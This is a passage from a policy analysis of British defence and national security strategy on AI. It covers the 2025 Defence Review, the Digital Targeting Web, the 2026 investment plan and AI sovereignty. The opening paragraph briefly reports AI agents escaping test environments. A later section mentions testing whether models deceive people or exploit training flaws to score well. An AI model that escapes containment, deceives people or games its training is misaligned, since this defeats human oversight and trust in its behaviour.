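Other critics accepted that ministers were sincere but thought they had the wrong priorities. Experts quoted in Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* objected that Sunak was paying too much attention to speculative catastrophes and too little to harm that AI was already doing. Gill and Shepley (2023), in *Government*, an article for the Institute for Government think tank, wanted ministers to put more effort into preparing Britain itself for change. Agents have since escaped from test environments,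 which weakens the first complaint in one respect. The second complaint has held up rather well, given that in February 2026 a minister did not name anyone responsible for coordinating the response to a loss of control.

The two motives are compatible as long as safety measures don't deter investment. A government can test models, publish research and host summits while courting AI companies, and it has to stay friendly with them to get access to their models. Legislation is a better test of a government's priorities because new laws might drive investment away. Sunak declined to legislate in 2023. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but more than two years after Labour took office, the committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI.

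## The 2025 Strategic Defence Review: AI as military equipment

The Starmer government published the Ministry of Defence's *The Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025) on 2 June 2025. The review treats AI as equipment that British forces need quickly, sets deadlines for getting it, and makes the Digital Targeting Web its main digital project. It does not mention the AI Security Institute, which had been renamed from the AI Safety Institute less than four months earlier. Ministers immediately accepted all 62 recommendations but did not publish the funding until 30 June 2026. By then the defence secretary, John Healey, had resigned over it.

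### The reviewers and their budget

Starmer commissioned the review within two weeks of the 2024 election and, unusually, gave it to outsiders. Lord Robertson led it with General Sir Richard Barrons, a retired army officer, and Fiona Hill, a foreign policy specialist. Six other reviewers assisted them, and more than 150 experts tested the ministry's proposals in 27 panels. The three leaders kept Healey, the prime minister and the chancellor informed as they wrote, and said the result should hold "no surprises" for the government. Ministers accepted everything the review recommended, which is less surprising given this contact.

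The reviewers had to assume that defence spending would reach 2.5% of GDP in April 2027, and 3% in the next Parliament if the economy allowed. They thought their proposals were affordable over ten years on that basis, but priced very few of them. Healey promised that a separate Defence Investment Plan, due in autumn 2025, would show what the ministry would buy.

### What the reviewers wanted from AI

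The reviewers took many of their lessons from Ukraine. Healey wrote in his foreword that drones now killed more people there than traditional artillery. The reviewers called a shift towards AI and autonomy "an immediate priority" and expected it to make British forces faster, more numerous and more destructive, at lower cost.

The Strategic Defence Review called for AI to analyse battlefield data as it arrived, predict threats and help commanders act before the enemy did. The Army was already working on this in Project ASGARD, which combines AI with digital networks and long-range weapons so that units can find and hit targets further away.

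The Strategic Defence Review proposed using autonomous systems to increase the amount of equipment the armed forces could field. It said the Army would probably need a "20-40-40" mix. Crewed vehicles would make up 20% of its equipment and control the rest. Another 40% would be machines that can survive repeated missions, such as surveillance drones, and the last 40% would be single-use weapons, including shells, missiles and one-way attack drones. The Navy would add uncrewed vessels to its frigates and use AI to pick out the sound of Russian submarines. In the RAF, autonomous aircraft would fly beside crewed jets. The review wanted a crewed jet to stay at the centre of this system until AI was trusted enough to replace it, but did not say how the RAF would know when that was.

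The review required the Army to increase its "lethality", meaning its combat power, tenfold compared with a conventional armoured brigade. This target is hard to interpret because another recommendation was for the ministry to establish a measure of the armed forces' lethality "as a starting point". The review apparently set the target before anyone had agreed how to measure it.

The reviewers also recommended that the ministry automate at least 20% of its human resources, finance and commercial work by July 2028 and move the military staff who did it to the front line. About 5,000 service personnel had jobs of this kind. This part of the review is the closest to Alexander Babuta's 2020 advice to start using AI in routine administration, where mistakes do least harm, but the reviewers did not suggest that the armed forces wait for the results before using AI in combat.

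### Deadlines and sums

The review's commitments on AI are scattered across several chapters, and some concern technology in general. The table gathers the main ones.

| Commitment | Deadline | Sum or share |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Targeting Web | 2027 | More than £1 billion |
| Defence-wide "Secret Cloud" for classified data | First usable version in 2026 | Not stated |
| Digital Warfighter group, to deploy technical specialists beside other troops | July 2026 | Not stated |
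| Move digital spending from current to next-generation systems | Every year | At least 10% of spending on the ministry's main digital platforms |
| UK Defence Innovation, to find and buy commercial technology | December 2025 | At least £400 million a year |
| Novel technologies | Every year, under a new procurement system due by March 2026 | At least 10% of the equipment procurement budget |
| Defence Uncrewed Systems Centre | Initial operation by February 2026 | Not stated |
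| Defence AI Investment Fund | None | Not stated |
| Cyber and Electromagnetic Command | Initial operation by the end of 2025 | Not stated |
| Automation of office functions | July 2028 | At least 20% |

The 10% for novel technologies is potentially the largest of these commitments, because it would recur every year and grow with the budget. It would also help protect new projects, which ministries under pressure tend to cut to rescue old ones. But neither this commitment nor the £400 million for UK Defence Innovation was new in June, because the Treasury had announced both in March 2025. "Novel technologies" also covers much besides AI, and a ministry short of money could label many purchases novel.

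The Strategic Defence Review proposed only one fund specifically for AI. It would be "protected", meaning that the ministry could not spend it on other purposes, and would go to the most promising uses. The review did not specify the fund's size or start date.

The targeting web depends on the Secret Cloud, which is cloud computing for secret material. In its 2022 strategy the ministry promised it by the end of that year, but in 2025 the reviewers were still calling for rapid progress on it.

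### One engagement through the Digital Targeting Web

The Digital Targeting Web would connect "sensors", "deciders" and "effectors", which are anything that can act on a target. The three services have mostly designed and bought their equipment separately, so information from a ship's radar may not reach an army missile battery in a form it can use. The reviewers wanted one network that any service could join. They chose the web as a "single digital mission" partly because they hoped a concrete project would force the ministry to fix its data and networks, after years of general appeals had failed.

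The Ministry of Defence's *UK to deliver pioneering battlefield system and bolster cyber warfare capabilities* announced the funding. UKPOL's *UK to Deploy ‘Digital Targeting Web’ and Launch New Cyber Command* reports an example in which a naval radar or a satellite identifies a threat and an F-35 jet or a drone deals with it. The review adds an offensive cyber operation as a third possible response. Suppose the threat is a small warship heading for a British task group. The public documents only outline what would happen, so the details here are illustrative.

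The first step is detection, in which a destroyer's radar picks up a moving object and a satellite photographs the same stretch of sea. Image-recognition software can find the vessel in the picture and suggest its type far faster than an analyst can. The software can also mistake a trawler for a missile boat, particularly in waters unlike those in its training data, and enemy decoys may cause further errors.

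The radar track and the photograph then go into a shared pool of data. A defence official told Janes (2025), a defence news publisher, that this would be a secure, cloud-based system managed by AI. The software has to work out whether the two reports describe one ship or two. Comparing independent sensors should catch some mistakes that radar alone would miss. But if the photograph is twenty minutes old, or someone is jamming satellite navigation, the software might treat the warship and a nearby ferry as one ship. An enemy who had broken into the network could add a ship that was never there. In any of these cases, the commander might see a single clear symbol on a screen, with no indication that it could be wrong.

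AI could then inform the decision by ranking the warship against other threats, listing the weapons within range and recommending one. A human commander should then judge whether the ship is a lawful target, whether an attack would cause disproportionate harm to civilians, and whether it might start a wider war. The ministry's 2022 policy also allows people to set limits in advance instead of judging each attack. Even a commander who approves each attack may add little to the decision, because most people given thirty seconds and one recommendation would probably accept it, especially if the last fifty had been right.

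What happens next depends on the effector. An F-35 pilot may notice that the target is a ferry and turn away. The operator of a remotely controlled drone could do the same if the radio link survives jamming. A one-way drone that loses its link has to rely on its own software or on instructions to abort. A cyber operation might disable the ship without killing anyone, but it would normally need access to the ship's systems obtained beforehand, and the National Cyber Force would carry it out rather than the task group. Sensors then check the result, but if the original identification was wrong, they may report a successful strike on the wrong ship.

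There is still a good case for the web. Missiles can arrive too quickly for a crew to telephone another service for help. A commander with several options can choose the least destructive one, and would waste fewer expensive missiles on cheap targets. Some of the errors above already happen in war without AI.

A faulty radar on an isolated ship misleads one crew, but a faulty report in the web could mislead everyone who uses it. The review described the ministry's level of cyber risk as "intolerable", and proposed to reduce it by retiring old systems and setting common security standards. The review was right that the ministry must fix this first, but it allowed only until 2027 both to do so and to build the web. JSP 936, the ministry's rulebook for AI, requires a new ethical risk assessment after any material change. Because new sensors and weapons will keep joining the web, the ministry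 could have to repeat that assessment almost continuously.

### Human control and the risks of AI

The Strategic Defence Review is inconsistent about whether AI would make decisions or advise the people making them. Its introduction describes networks in which military systems are "making decisions at machine-speed", but its account of Project ASGARD refers to "machine-speed decision support", which leaves the decision to a person. The review contains no rule on when each arrangement applies, and the word "deciders" in its description of the targeting web could cover either.

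The 2022 policy on autonomous weapons remained in force, so the omission removed no safeguard. But the government's main statement on defence now urged the forces to adopt AI weapons in large numbers without restating the limits on them. The Strategic Defence Review was clearer on nuclear weapons, repeating that only the prime minister can authorise their use and keeping the 2021 reservation about "emerging technologies" that might do comparable harm. It did not discuss the use of AI to warn of an attack, which had worried the Lords committee in 2023.

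Most of the dangers named in the Strategic Defence Review come from other people's technology. The reviewers expected AI, together with quantum computing and reliance on satellites, to bring the most disruptive changes in cyber threats. They warned that engineering biology could produce new pathogens, that regulation was falling behind, and that Britain's competitors were "unlikely to adhere to common ethical standards". This last point is plausible, but it is both a reason to have good defences against reckless use of AI and an excuse for copying it. The reviewers did not say which they meant. They proposed no talks with rivals about military AI, although they wanted to keep military channels open with China to avoid miscalculation.

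The Strategic Defence Review described forecasts of the arrival of artificial general intelligence as "uncertain but shortening", with profound implications for defence. It listed the technology among those that were redefining warfare, although GCHQ had called such machines science fiction in 2021.

The reviewers argued that better data and digital systems would help prepare for artificial general intelligence, much as they would for any other software. They did not ask whether the armed forces could control such a system, or what Britain should do if another state lost control of one. The review does not mention frontier AI, AISI or loss of control. It directs the Ministry of Defence to work with the science department, which includes AISI, but on matters such as research, skills and the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for growth and adoption.

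This silence is more likely to reflect the reviewers' view of caution as mainly a fault than a belief that the subject belonged to another department. They made recommendations on cadets in schools, the capacity of the health service and the financial sector, so they did not feel confined to the ministry's own business. They complained of risk aversion throughout the ministry, with some reason, since contracts for projects worth more than £20 million took an average of six and a half years to award. After eleven months studying such delays, they may have been reluctant to add another safety check.

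### A year without a budget

The Defence Investment Plan had still not been published by the end of autumn 2025. Dods Political Intelligence's *The Defence Investment Plan* notes that the ministry had published no detailed investment plan since 2023, and that the National Audit Office had found a gap of £16.9 billion between the cost of the equipment the ministry wanted and the money available. Several of the review's deadlines fell during the delay, including those for the Uncrewed Systems Centre and the new procurement system. Companies knew that Britain wanted drones and AI in large numbers, but not what the ministry would order.

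Healey resigned in June 2026 because of the funding. Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, referred to him as the former defence secretary on 15 June in *2026 Statement on the Government’s Defence Investment Plan* (Pollard, 2026). Pollard said that he had worked "in lockstep" with Healey, which suggests that the dispute was with people outside the ministry. Healey's successor, Dan Jarvis, was the minister who had faced the question in February of whether the National Risk Register would include loss of control over AI.

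Jarvis told MPs in the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Investment Plan oral statement* that his predecessor, Healey, had explained why he could not support an earlier version of the plan, and promised to say what had changed. The total was now £1.5 billion higher than when Jarvis took the job a couple of weeks before. That is about 0.5% of the four-year budget, so if Healey objected to the overall level of spending, the increase probably would not have satisfied him.

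Starmer launched the plan on 30 June at a drone factory. He had announced his resignation eight days earlier, the trade publication Army Technology (2026) reported, so his successor, Andy Burnham, would have to carry out the plan.

### What the 2026 plan pays for

The Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) allocates £298 billion over the four years to 2029–30, £15 billion more than the Treasury had agreed the year before. This would take defence spending to 2.7% of GDP. According to Jarvis, most of the extra money is for day-to-day costs, such as training and keeping ships and aircraft available, so little of it will buy new technology. There is a strong case for this spending when the forces cannot put their existing ships to sea, but the review's emphasis on transformation might have led readers to expect a larger share for new technology.

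More than £5 billion, less than 2% of the total, will go on drones and other autonomous systems. Ministers called this the largest investment of its kind in British defence. The priced items in the plan come to about £4.8 billion. About £2.9 billion of that is for systems at sea, including at least £1.3 billion for a partly uncrewed fleet and £1.1 billion for autonomous minehunting. The Army and RAF get smaller programmes, including Project NYX, which will spend £220 million on up to 24 armed autonomous drones to fly with Apache helicopters. That is more than £9 million per drone, perhaps because the sum includes development, and far more than the cost of the cheap, disposable drones that the reviewers admired in Ukraine.

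This £5 billion probably overlaps a good deal with the similar sum that ministers announced in 2025, so adding the two would be a mistake. The Ministry of Defence's *Major £5 billion technology investment accelerates UK defence innovation* covered laser weapons as well as autonomy, and described just over £2 billion of the autonomy money as new.

Spending labelled as AI is much smaller. The plan's chapter on the subject lists four items, which total £300 million, or about 0.1% of the budget:

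- £100 million for Taskforce RAID, the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce
- £100 million for Project FRONTIER, which builds tools to support decisions, and related work
- £80 million for software to help Army commanders decide faster
- £20 million to analyse data from underwater surveillance

The ministry says it will spend far more on AI inside larger programmes, such as the targeting web and the new fighter aircraft. This is surely true, since an autonomous jet needs AI. Because this spending is inside larger programmes, nobody outside the ministry can work out how much Britain spends on military AI, just as they could not in 2021.

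The plan treats Taskforce RAID as the AI Investment Fund that the reviewers requested. The taskforce gets an average of £25 million a year and will work in bursts of six to nine months on four problems: automating military planning, running swarms of drones, combining intelligence from many sources, and operating where the enemy is jamming signals. It reports directly to the chief of the defence staff and has "permissions and operating freedoms" to let it move quickly. The chapter does not explain which normal rules these freedoms relax. This omission matters most for swarms. One person cannot examine every target that dozens of drones may find at once, so human involvement will probably mean setting limits beforehand.

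The ministry's first delivery update against the plan is due by July 2027, so Parliament had not received a formal account of progress by the end of 2026. The table shows where the AI promises stood when the plan came out.

| Promise in June 2025 | Money to 2029–30 | Position on 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Targeting Web in 2027 | £1.8 billion | Full capability due between 2030 and 2035 |
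| First version of the Secret Cloud in 2026 | Part of the money for the web | Due later in 2026 |
| Digital Warfighter group by July 2026 | Not stated | Work under way |
| AI Investment Fund | £100 million | Taskforce RAID announced that month |
| UK Defence Innovation, at least £400 million a year | £1.6 billion | Funded at exactly the promised minimum |
| Uncrewed Systems Centre by February 2026 | £310 million | Established in Swindon |
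| Cyber and Electromagnetic Command by the end of 2025 | £2.5 billion for the whole field | Ministry growing a "Cyber and Electromagnetic Force" |
| 10% of equipment spending on novel technologies | No figure in the plan's executive summary | Unclear |
| 20% of office functions automated by July 2028 | May draw on a £500 million modernisation fund | Not yet due |

Healey had written that the targeting web would be "delivered in 2027". In 2026 the ministry raised the budget and planned to spend at least another £17 billion on the web and the digital systems that support it between 2030 and 2035. But the chapter on the web does not repeat the 2027 date, and it leaves full capability to the next decade. Ministers could still claim to have met that date by connecting a few sensors and weapons in 2027, but this would change what the promise meant. A gradual start might be safer, because the forces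 could find faults while the network was small.

The 2026 plan does slightly more than the review about what AI might become. Project FRONTIER is supposed to prepare the ministry for "Transformational AI", which the AI chapter does not define. The ministry also promised a new strategic approach to AI and clear policies on dependable and responsible use, mainly because it needed the trust of its staff and the public. It gave no dates for any of these. Narayan's £115 million for biosecurity and AI incidents also comes from the plan, but it is not among the four items in the AI chapter. If it is separate from the money for those items, the government allocated more than a third as much to those dangers as to all the military projects that the ministry labelled as AI.

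### Critics and replies

Critics of the review mostly doubted that the ministry could carry it out. RUSI's *The Strategic Defence Review and the Challenge of Turning Ambition into Action* observes that the targets are largely about setting up institutions and processes, and that the targeting web is one of the few capabilities with a date. It also argues that faster procurement would need a cultural change that the ministry has consistently struggled to achieve. The record a year later supports these doubts. The ministry had its Uncrewed Systems Centre and a new AI taskforce, which it could create simply by deciding to, but delivery of the full targeting web had slipped into the 2030s.

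*The UK Strategic Defence Review (SDR), cyber and British warfare*, published by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, calls the review strong on rhetoric and finds that the new cyber command leaves questions unanswered. The command would coordinate cyber and electronic warfare across the forces and direct their cyber defences, but the National Cyber Force would still carry out attacks, and another official would set the security standards. In the engagement described above, a commander who wanted to disable the warship by cyber attack would need several organisations to agree quickly.

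Elcano also thinks the review's ideas look like a rediscovery of the "Revolution in Military Affairs", a theory fashionable in the 1990s whose supporters expected sensors, computer networks and precise weapons to transform war. The resemblance is strong, and Britain's wars in Iraq and Afghanistan gave reason to doubt that better targeting wins a war by itself. However, the reviewers did not expect technology to replace numbers. They opposed any further cut in full-time troops and wanted larger stocks of ammunition and more reservists.

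The investment plan drew complaints about the period it covered and its size. Army Technology pointed out that it gave clarity for four years, although ministers had spoken of a decade, and that it apparently provided less money than earlier ambitions implied. Its sister publication Airforce Technology judged that the money would arrive too slowly to deter Russia credibly. The law firm Clifford Chance, in *The UK Defence Investment Plan* (2026), reported early doubts about whether Britain was on course to meet its NATO commitment to spend 3.5% of GDP on defence by 2035.

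Jarvis replied in his foreword that Britain would keep that promise. He left the question of how to the next spending review, in which defence would be the first priority. The ministry also defended leaving much of the money after 2030 unallocated, because it expected to buy technology that nobody had yet invented. This is sensible for drones, since a model chosen now might be obsolete in two years. The argument is less convincing for a company deciding whether to build a factory, and leaving the money unallocated also lets the ministry postpone some difficult choices.

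Expecting scepticism, the reviewers admitted that earlier reviews had promised "transformation" but seldom delivered it, and said they had set deadlines for that reason. In Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025), a member of the team argued that the ministry had repeatedly cut digital projects to pay for older equipment, and had "raided the future to pay for the past". The article bases its argument on "tempo dominance", the principle that whichever side learns and adapts fastest will win.

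That principle is more persuasive than the demand for decisions at machine speed, though the two are easy to confuse. An army that notices its drones are failing and replaces the software within a week is adapting quickly, and it can still give a commander time to think before each attack. It needs honest testing to discover the failures. The reviewers complained that innovation now happened in days and weeks while the ministry worked in years, and the government then took almost thirteen months to cost their recommendations.

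## The 2025 National Security Strategy: control over AI supply

The Starmer government published its National Security Strategy (Command Paper 1338) on 24 June 2025, three weeks after the Strategic Defence Review. The review treated AI as equipment for the armed forces, while the strategy focused more on who supplies it. Ministers accepted that Britain could not build everything it needed in AI by itself, but they wanted enough control over the supply to prevent anyone from using it to coerce the country. They called this "sovereign capability" but did not define the term, and they declined to do so when a parliamentary committee asked in March 2026.

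### An agenda in three parts

The strategy has three pillars: security at home, strength abroad, and "sovereign and asymmetric capabilities". The passage on Britain's position in AI comes under the third, which the government summarises as a way of "reducing our dependence on others and their ability to coerce us".

Ministers also set out an agenda for AI and other frontier technologies. It has three parts, according to techUK's *National Security Strategy sets out new government spending commitments* (2025). The table groups the main AI commitments by part.

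| Part of the agenda | Main commitments |
|---|---|
| More national capacity | At least 20 times more sovereign computing power by 2030; a Sovereign AI Unit; AI Growth Zones; easier access to power and planning help for investors; a 100-megawatt data centre at Culham in Oxfordshire, which might grow to 500 |
| Faster adoption in key sectors | Wider use of AI in business, public services, defence and security; an AI Adoption Fund; support for companies that check other companies' AI |
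| Better understanding of national security risks | Keep AISI and help it attract and retain staff; build up the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre, a part of GCHQ |

The strategy gives much less attention to understanding AI's risks than to capacity and adoption. techUK lists ten earlier AI commitments that ministers repeated in the strategy, and only two, on AISI and the cyber security centre, are mainly about risk. Support for companies that check AI systems might count as a third, although ministers also hoped it would create a new industry. The commitments on capacity include quantities and a date, whereas the one on AISI is to keep a body that already existed. That commitment was still useful because AISI has to compete for staff with companies that pay far more.

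techUK describes the third part as a matter of understanding the security risk "of AI adoption". That covers a hospital or an army unit that takes up an unreliable system. It fits less well with a dangerous model that a foreign company has built and nobody in Britain has adopted. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy lists "the rapid and uncontrolled pace of emerging technologies" among the threats in the strategy, but there the uncontrolled thing is the pace of change. None of the commitments in techUK's list mentions loss of control, though AISI was already studying it.

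Ministers listed regulation as part of national capacity, alongside data, research, investment and talent. They apparently saw it as another way to help an industry grow.

Much of this agenda came from the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's representatives before the Bletchley summit, wrote for the Starmer government. Ministers launched the plan in January 2025. The next month, Kyle told Parliament that it would create one of the world's biggest clusters of AI innovation, but only if Britain could mitigate the risks. The Sunak government had made much the same argument in April 2023, when Donelan presented safety as a condition for adoption.

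### What "sovereign" and "asymmetric" mean

Sovereign capability generally means that a country can "autonomously develop, sustain and control" a critical technology and its supply chain. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy took this wording from the defence industry. Hardly any country could meet that standard in AI, because the chips, chipmaking machines, data centres and trained models come from different places. The Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank, told the committee that end-to-end sovereignty was "realistically near impossible".

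Ministers also concluded, according to techUK's summary, that complete independence in AI and quantum computing will not always be possible. They therefore plan to develop a baseline of sovereign capability and strengthen Britain's "asymmetric position" among the countries and companies that make the technology. Britain will get some technologies from allies through reciprocal agreements.

In the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Oral evidence* (2025), Sir Anthony Finkelstein, a former chief scientific adviser for national security, defined an asymmetric capability as a "durable and asymmetric edge" that competitors cannot easily copy, replace or remove. The usual example is the Dutch company ASML. The Netherlands does not make the most advanced chips, but ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to produce them.

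The baseline would help Britain cope if a supplier cut it off, and the asymmetric strength would give the supplier a reason not to. Asymmetric strength is the more ambitious aim, and it is unclear what Britain's equivalent of ASML would be. The strategy's candidates in semiconductors include chip design, photonics (which uses light to carry information) and advanced packaging. Sir Nigel Shadbolt, an Oxford computer scientist who gave evidence alongside Finkelstein, suggested health data and Britain's work on AI alignment.

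These strengths would be hard to use as leverage. Britain could threaten to stop testing American models, for example, but if it carried out the threat it would know less about models its own citizens were using. AISI's reputation did not prevent the White House from blocking its access to new models in September 2026, though it may have helped end the dispute.

Finkelstein said that some of the strategy's terminology had its "distant origin" in the Integrated Review and, before that, in a paper he had helped to write. But in 2021 officials worried about depending on "non-allied sources of supply", which did not include American companies. The 2025 strategy aimed to depend less on "others" and made no exception for allies.

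### What a ministry can and cannot control

Suppose the Home Office uses an American company's frontier model to summarise asylum claims. Caseworkers upload files to a data centre where the model runs, and receive summaries back. The department never holds a copy of the model. The example is invented, but any ministry that rents a foreign model would be in roughly this position.

| | What the ministry can do | What it cannot do |
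|---|---|---|
| Access | Negotiate a notice period and keep a second supplier ready | Stop the company or its government from ending the service |
| Updates | Test each new version on old cases before switching | Keep an old version for ever, or decide what changes |
| Data | Choose what to send, require storage in Britain and forbid training on it | Fully protect data that an American company holds from American legal demands |
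| Price | Fix it for the length of the contract | Fix it at renewal, when staff have come to rely on the service |
| Safeguards | Add its own filters and human checks | Inspect the training in full, or rewrite the limits that the company has set |

Losing access to a model is the most dramatic problem. On 16 June 2026 a member of the House of Lords told ministers that President Trump had given the American company Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off all non-US citizens from two of its models, Mythos and Fable. If that account is right, a notice period in a contract would have given little protection. A second supplier would help only if it came from outside the United States, since an American order could cover every American company. The Home Office could go back to reading files by hand, but would build up a backlog. A team that relied on the same model to detect cyber attacks might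 be vulnerable within the hour.

Updates are less dramatic but probably cause difficulty more often. Many asylum claims describe torture, so if the company released a version that was more cautious about violence, its summaries could leave out the most important evidence without any warning. A department that tested the new version on old files would catch this and could complain. But the company would decide whether to change the model, and it might have millions of other customers who preferred the cautious version.

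The department has more control over data, because it decides what to share. But American law can require an American company to hand over data the company controls, even if the servers are in Britain. Removing names helps, but an account of someone's escape from a particular village may still identify them.

A ministry could avoid some of these problems by downloading an open model, which its developer lets anyone copy and run. Nobody could withdraw the model or raise its price, and the ministry could keep the same version for as long as it liked. But it would need its own chips and specialists, and would have to find and repair faults itself. A model trained in Britain would give it even more control but cost much more.

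Even so, a government can own a British model and still be unable to control what it does. Shadbolt told the committee that sovereign capability in AI meant being able to "understand, test and govern" systems as well as to develop, own or host them. He said testers should check, for example, whether a model can deceive people or exploits a flaw in its training to score well without doing what its developers wanted.

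On this view, the third part of the strategy's agenda is as much a part of sovereignty as the data centres. A ministry that can test a foreign model thoroughly may be safer than one that owns a British model it does not understand. But testing would not have helped with the 90-minute order, so a government needs control over supply as well as the ability to test.

Finkelstein thought ministers should work out the baseline from threats instead of going through a list of technologies. At the Home Office, officials would ask what would happen if the service stopped for a month or an enemy tampered with it, then decide what Britain had to be able to do itself. He put most weight on Britain knowing enough to be a "smart customer", to check its supply chains and, if necessary, to start building the technology from scratch.

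### Progress after publication

Parliament soon asked what had happened to the agenda. In a September 2025 answer, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *National Security* (2025), Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, listed the twentyfold increase in public computing power, a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million, investment in research through AISI and a future strategy on AI for science. He said his department would also work with the Ministry of Defence to get new technology to the armed forces faster, partly through the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, which invests public money in companies alongside private investors.

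The MP for Huntingdon asked again in October about progress on the agenda, and Narayan referred him to the September answer. A separate question that month concerned Britain's asymmetric position in AI. Narayan replied that the Sovereign AI Unit would buy shares in British businesses and use other means to turn them into "national champions". He also gave sums for computing:

- over £1 billion to expand the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded computers, at least twentyfold by 2030
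- up to £750 million for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh

These answers mostly describe plans and budgets, which is understandable given that the strategy had been published only four months earlier. They do not explain how to tell whether Britain's position had strengthened. The October answer on asymmetry also leaves out risk, and the September answer mentions AISI only as a place where the government funds research.

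The £500 million is useful for start-ups but small for frontier AI. In 2023, Blair and Hague expected single training runs to cost a billion dollars. Lord Sedwill, a former national security adviser who sits on the joint committee, pointed out that the strategy promised at least £86 billion for innovation of all kinds by the end of the decade. The unit's budget is about 0.6% of that. Computer Weekly reported that the unit's Sovereign AI Fund had chosen its first group of start-ups by spring 2026.

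Buying shares does not by itself keep a company British. Ministers presumably want to avoid a repeat of Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind. The government can now block such a sale under the National Security and Investment Act, which covers 17 sensitive areas of the economy, including AI. But founders and investors may be less keen on Britain if they cannot sell to the highest bidder.

A publicly owned supercomputer makes researchers less dependent on foreign cloud companies, but its chips come largely from abroad. A twentyfold expansion could therefore make Britain more dependent on foreign chip suppliers. The Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at Cambridge, argued more generally in a November brief that infrastructure spending should reduce "strategic dependencies", and that partnerships should build long-term British capacity as well as provide access to technology now.

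The brief mainly criticised British policy for being too fragmented. The government funded research, data centres and partnerships without connecting them well enough to the businesses and public services that might adopt the results. The Bennett School warned that this could leave Britain without "the autonomy to make strategic choices" despite "substantial commitments". For example, the Sovereign AI Unit could invest in a start-up, but the Home Office could still buy an American product because it was cheaper and already approved. The start-up would then look abroad for customers, and perhaps for a company to buy it.

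Shadbolt also feared that the "siren call" of large amounts of computing power would lead Britain to give foreign companies access to its health records and other public data for far less than they were worth. Baroness Kidron, a committee member, had asked him about reported deals with the United States, which signed a technology agreement with Britain in September 2025. Shadbolt did not oppose such deals, but he wanted the government to work out the data's value first and said it had poor methods for doing so.

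In October, RUSI (2025) published a study of Britain's strengths, risks and dependencies in disruptive technologies. It observed that the links between countries' research and innovation had made competition over technology international. If so, Britain cannot compete through domestic spending alone. RUSI also thanked people in the national security community who had "challenged themselves to break siloes and silence" by taking part, which suggests that the government's knowledge of its dependencies is scattered and that few people discuss it openly.

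The Ministry of Defence shared the concern about suppliers. Luke Pollard, then a defence minister, told the Labour MP Chris Bloore that AI, "including frontier AI", presented both risks and opportunities for Britain. According to UK Defence Journal, he warned that most of the development of advanced AI was taking place in a small number of overseas jurisdictions, which could threaten Britain's security and freedom of action. "Frontier AI" was the term used at the Bletchley summit, but the risk Pollard described was foreign control of the technology.

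A peer asked whether the government had assessed the risk of superintelligent AI to national security. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied in November 2025 that there was considerable debate and uncertainty about such systems, but "the possibility of their development must be taken seriously". In February 2026 an MP asked how the science department defined loss of control and whether other departments shared the definition. Narayan replied in March that models could pose new risks "by behaving in unintended or unforeseen ways", and that many experts took the possibility of losing control seriously. Ministers were evidently willing to discuss the subject, but they usually did so when asked directly, and much less when they reported on the strategy.

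### Kendall's speech at RUSI

In a speech at RUSI on 28 April 2026, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, gave the fullest account of what ministers meant by sovereignty. The UK government's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* quotes her saying that AI sovereignty was about "reducing over dependencies and increasing resilience in key national strategic priorities". She said it did not mean isolation, and that Britain would keep using the best technology and welcoming foreign investment.

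Kendall said that five companies controlled 70% of the world's computing power for AI. She proposed concentrating on a few things that Britain did better than anyone, so that others could never exclude it. She wanted the country to be a "keystone" in the world's technology, which is the same idea as the strategy's asymmetric position.

She proposed that the government make a "decisive move" towards backing British AI companies, especially in areas where Britain was already strong. She also proposed that it work more closely, including on standards for how people use AI, with other middle powers, countries with advanced economies but far less influence than the United States or China. Computer Weekly reported that the government had recently invited foreign ministers from countries including Australia, Canada and South Korea to discuss technology and other economic problems. Such a group would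 have more bargaining power than Britain alone if its members could agree on their demands.

The main new commitment was an AI hardware plan to secure British capability in chips and the semiconductor technologies behind them. The plan addressed the weakness in the spending on supercomputers and a gap dating from the Integrated Review's case study on AI. The announcement gave no budget or date for it. Britain is unlikely to manufacture the most advanced chips, so the plan will probably depend on chip design and specialised components.

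Kendall also rejected calls to pause AI development. According to the press release, she called a pause "a double betrayal" of British talent and British interests, and said the real choice was between a Britain that shaped its own future with AI and one left at its mercy. RUSI's website gave a slightly different account, in which the betrayal was a failure to invest in British AI.

A government could invest heavily in British chips, testing and medical AI while supporting an international pause on the most powerful models. Kendall's argument works well against a pause by Britain alone, which would achieve little because most frontier models come from American companies. It does not apply to the six-month pause by every laboratory proposed in the open letter of March 2023. She could also have defended sovereignty without rejecting a general pause, since a pause among the leaders would give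 followers such as Britain time to catch up.

She cited AISI as one of Britain's strengths and said it was shaping how other countries approached safety and security. Some recent evidence supported this. In a speech that month, which the UK government (2026) published, the security minister said AISI had tested Anthropic's new Mythos model. In Anthropic's own testing, Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems. Britain had therefore been able to examine a foreign model with serious consequences for British security, but only because Anthropic, an American company, allowed it.

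### The joint committee and the missing definition

The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy opened its inquiry in the month the strategy came out. At the session on sovereign capabilities in November 2025, the committee's chair, Matt Western, said many observers thought this was the least developed of the strategy's three pillars. Finkelstein described it as "fine as far as it goes, which is not that far".

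Liam Byrne read out three groups of capabilities from the strategy. The first contained the nuclear deterrent, nuclear submarines and cryptography. The second, which included warships and munitions, needed varying degrees of independence. The third consisted of industries that needed action, such as steel, batteries and semiconductors. Byrne thought the lists sounded "a bit vague" for companies deciding where to invest. AI was not on them as he read them, so its required level of independence was even less clear. The industry body ADS complained that the strategy did not explain which capabilities Britain would own outright and which it would get through partners, a question that the own-collaborate-access framework should have settled four years earlier.

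Byrne also asked who was in charge of drawing up a better list. Shadbolt did not think the job belonged to any single department, and wanted a dialogue between government, companies, universities and regulators. When Byrne asked whether such a dialogue would start on its own, Shadbolt said it would not.

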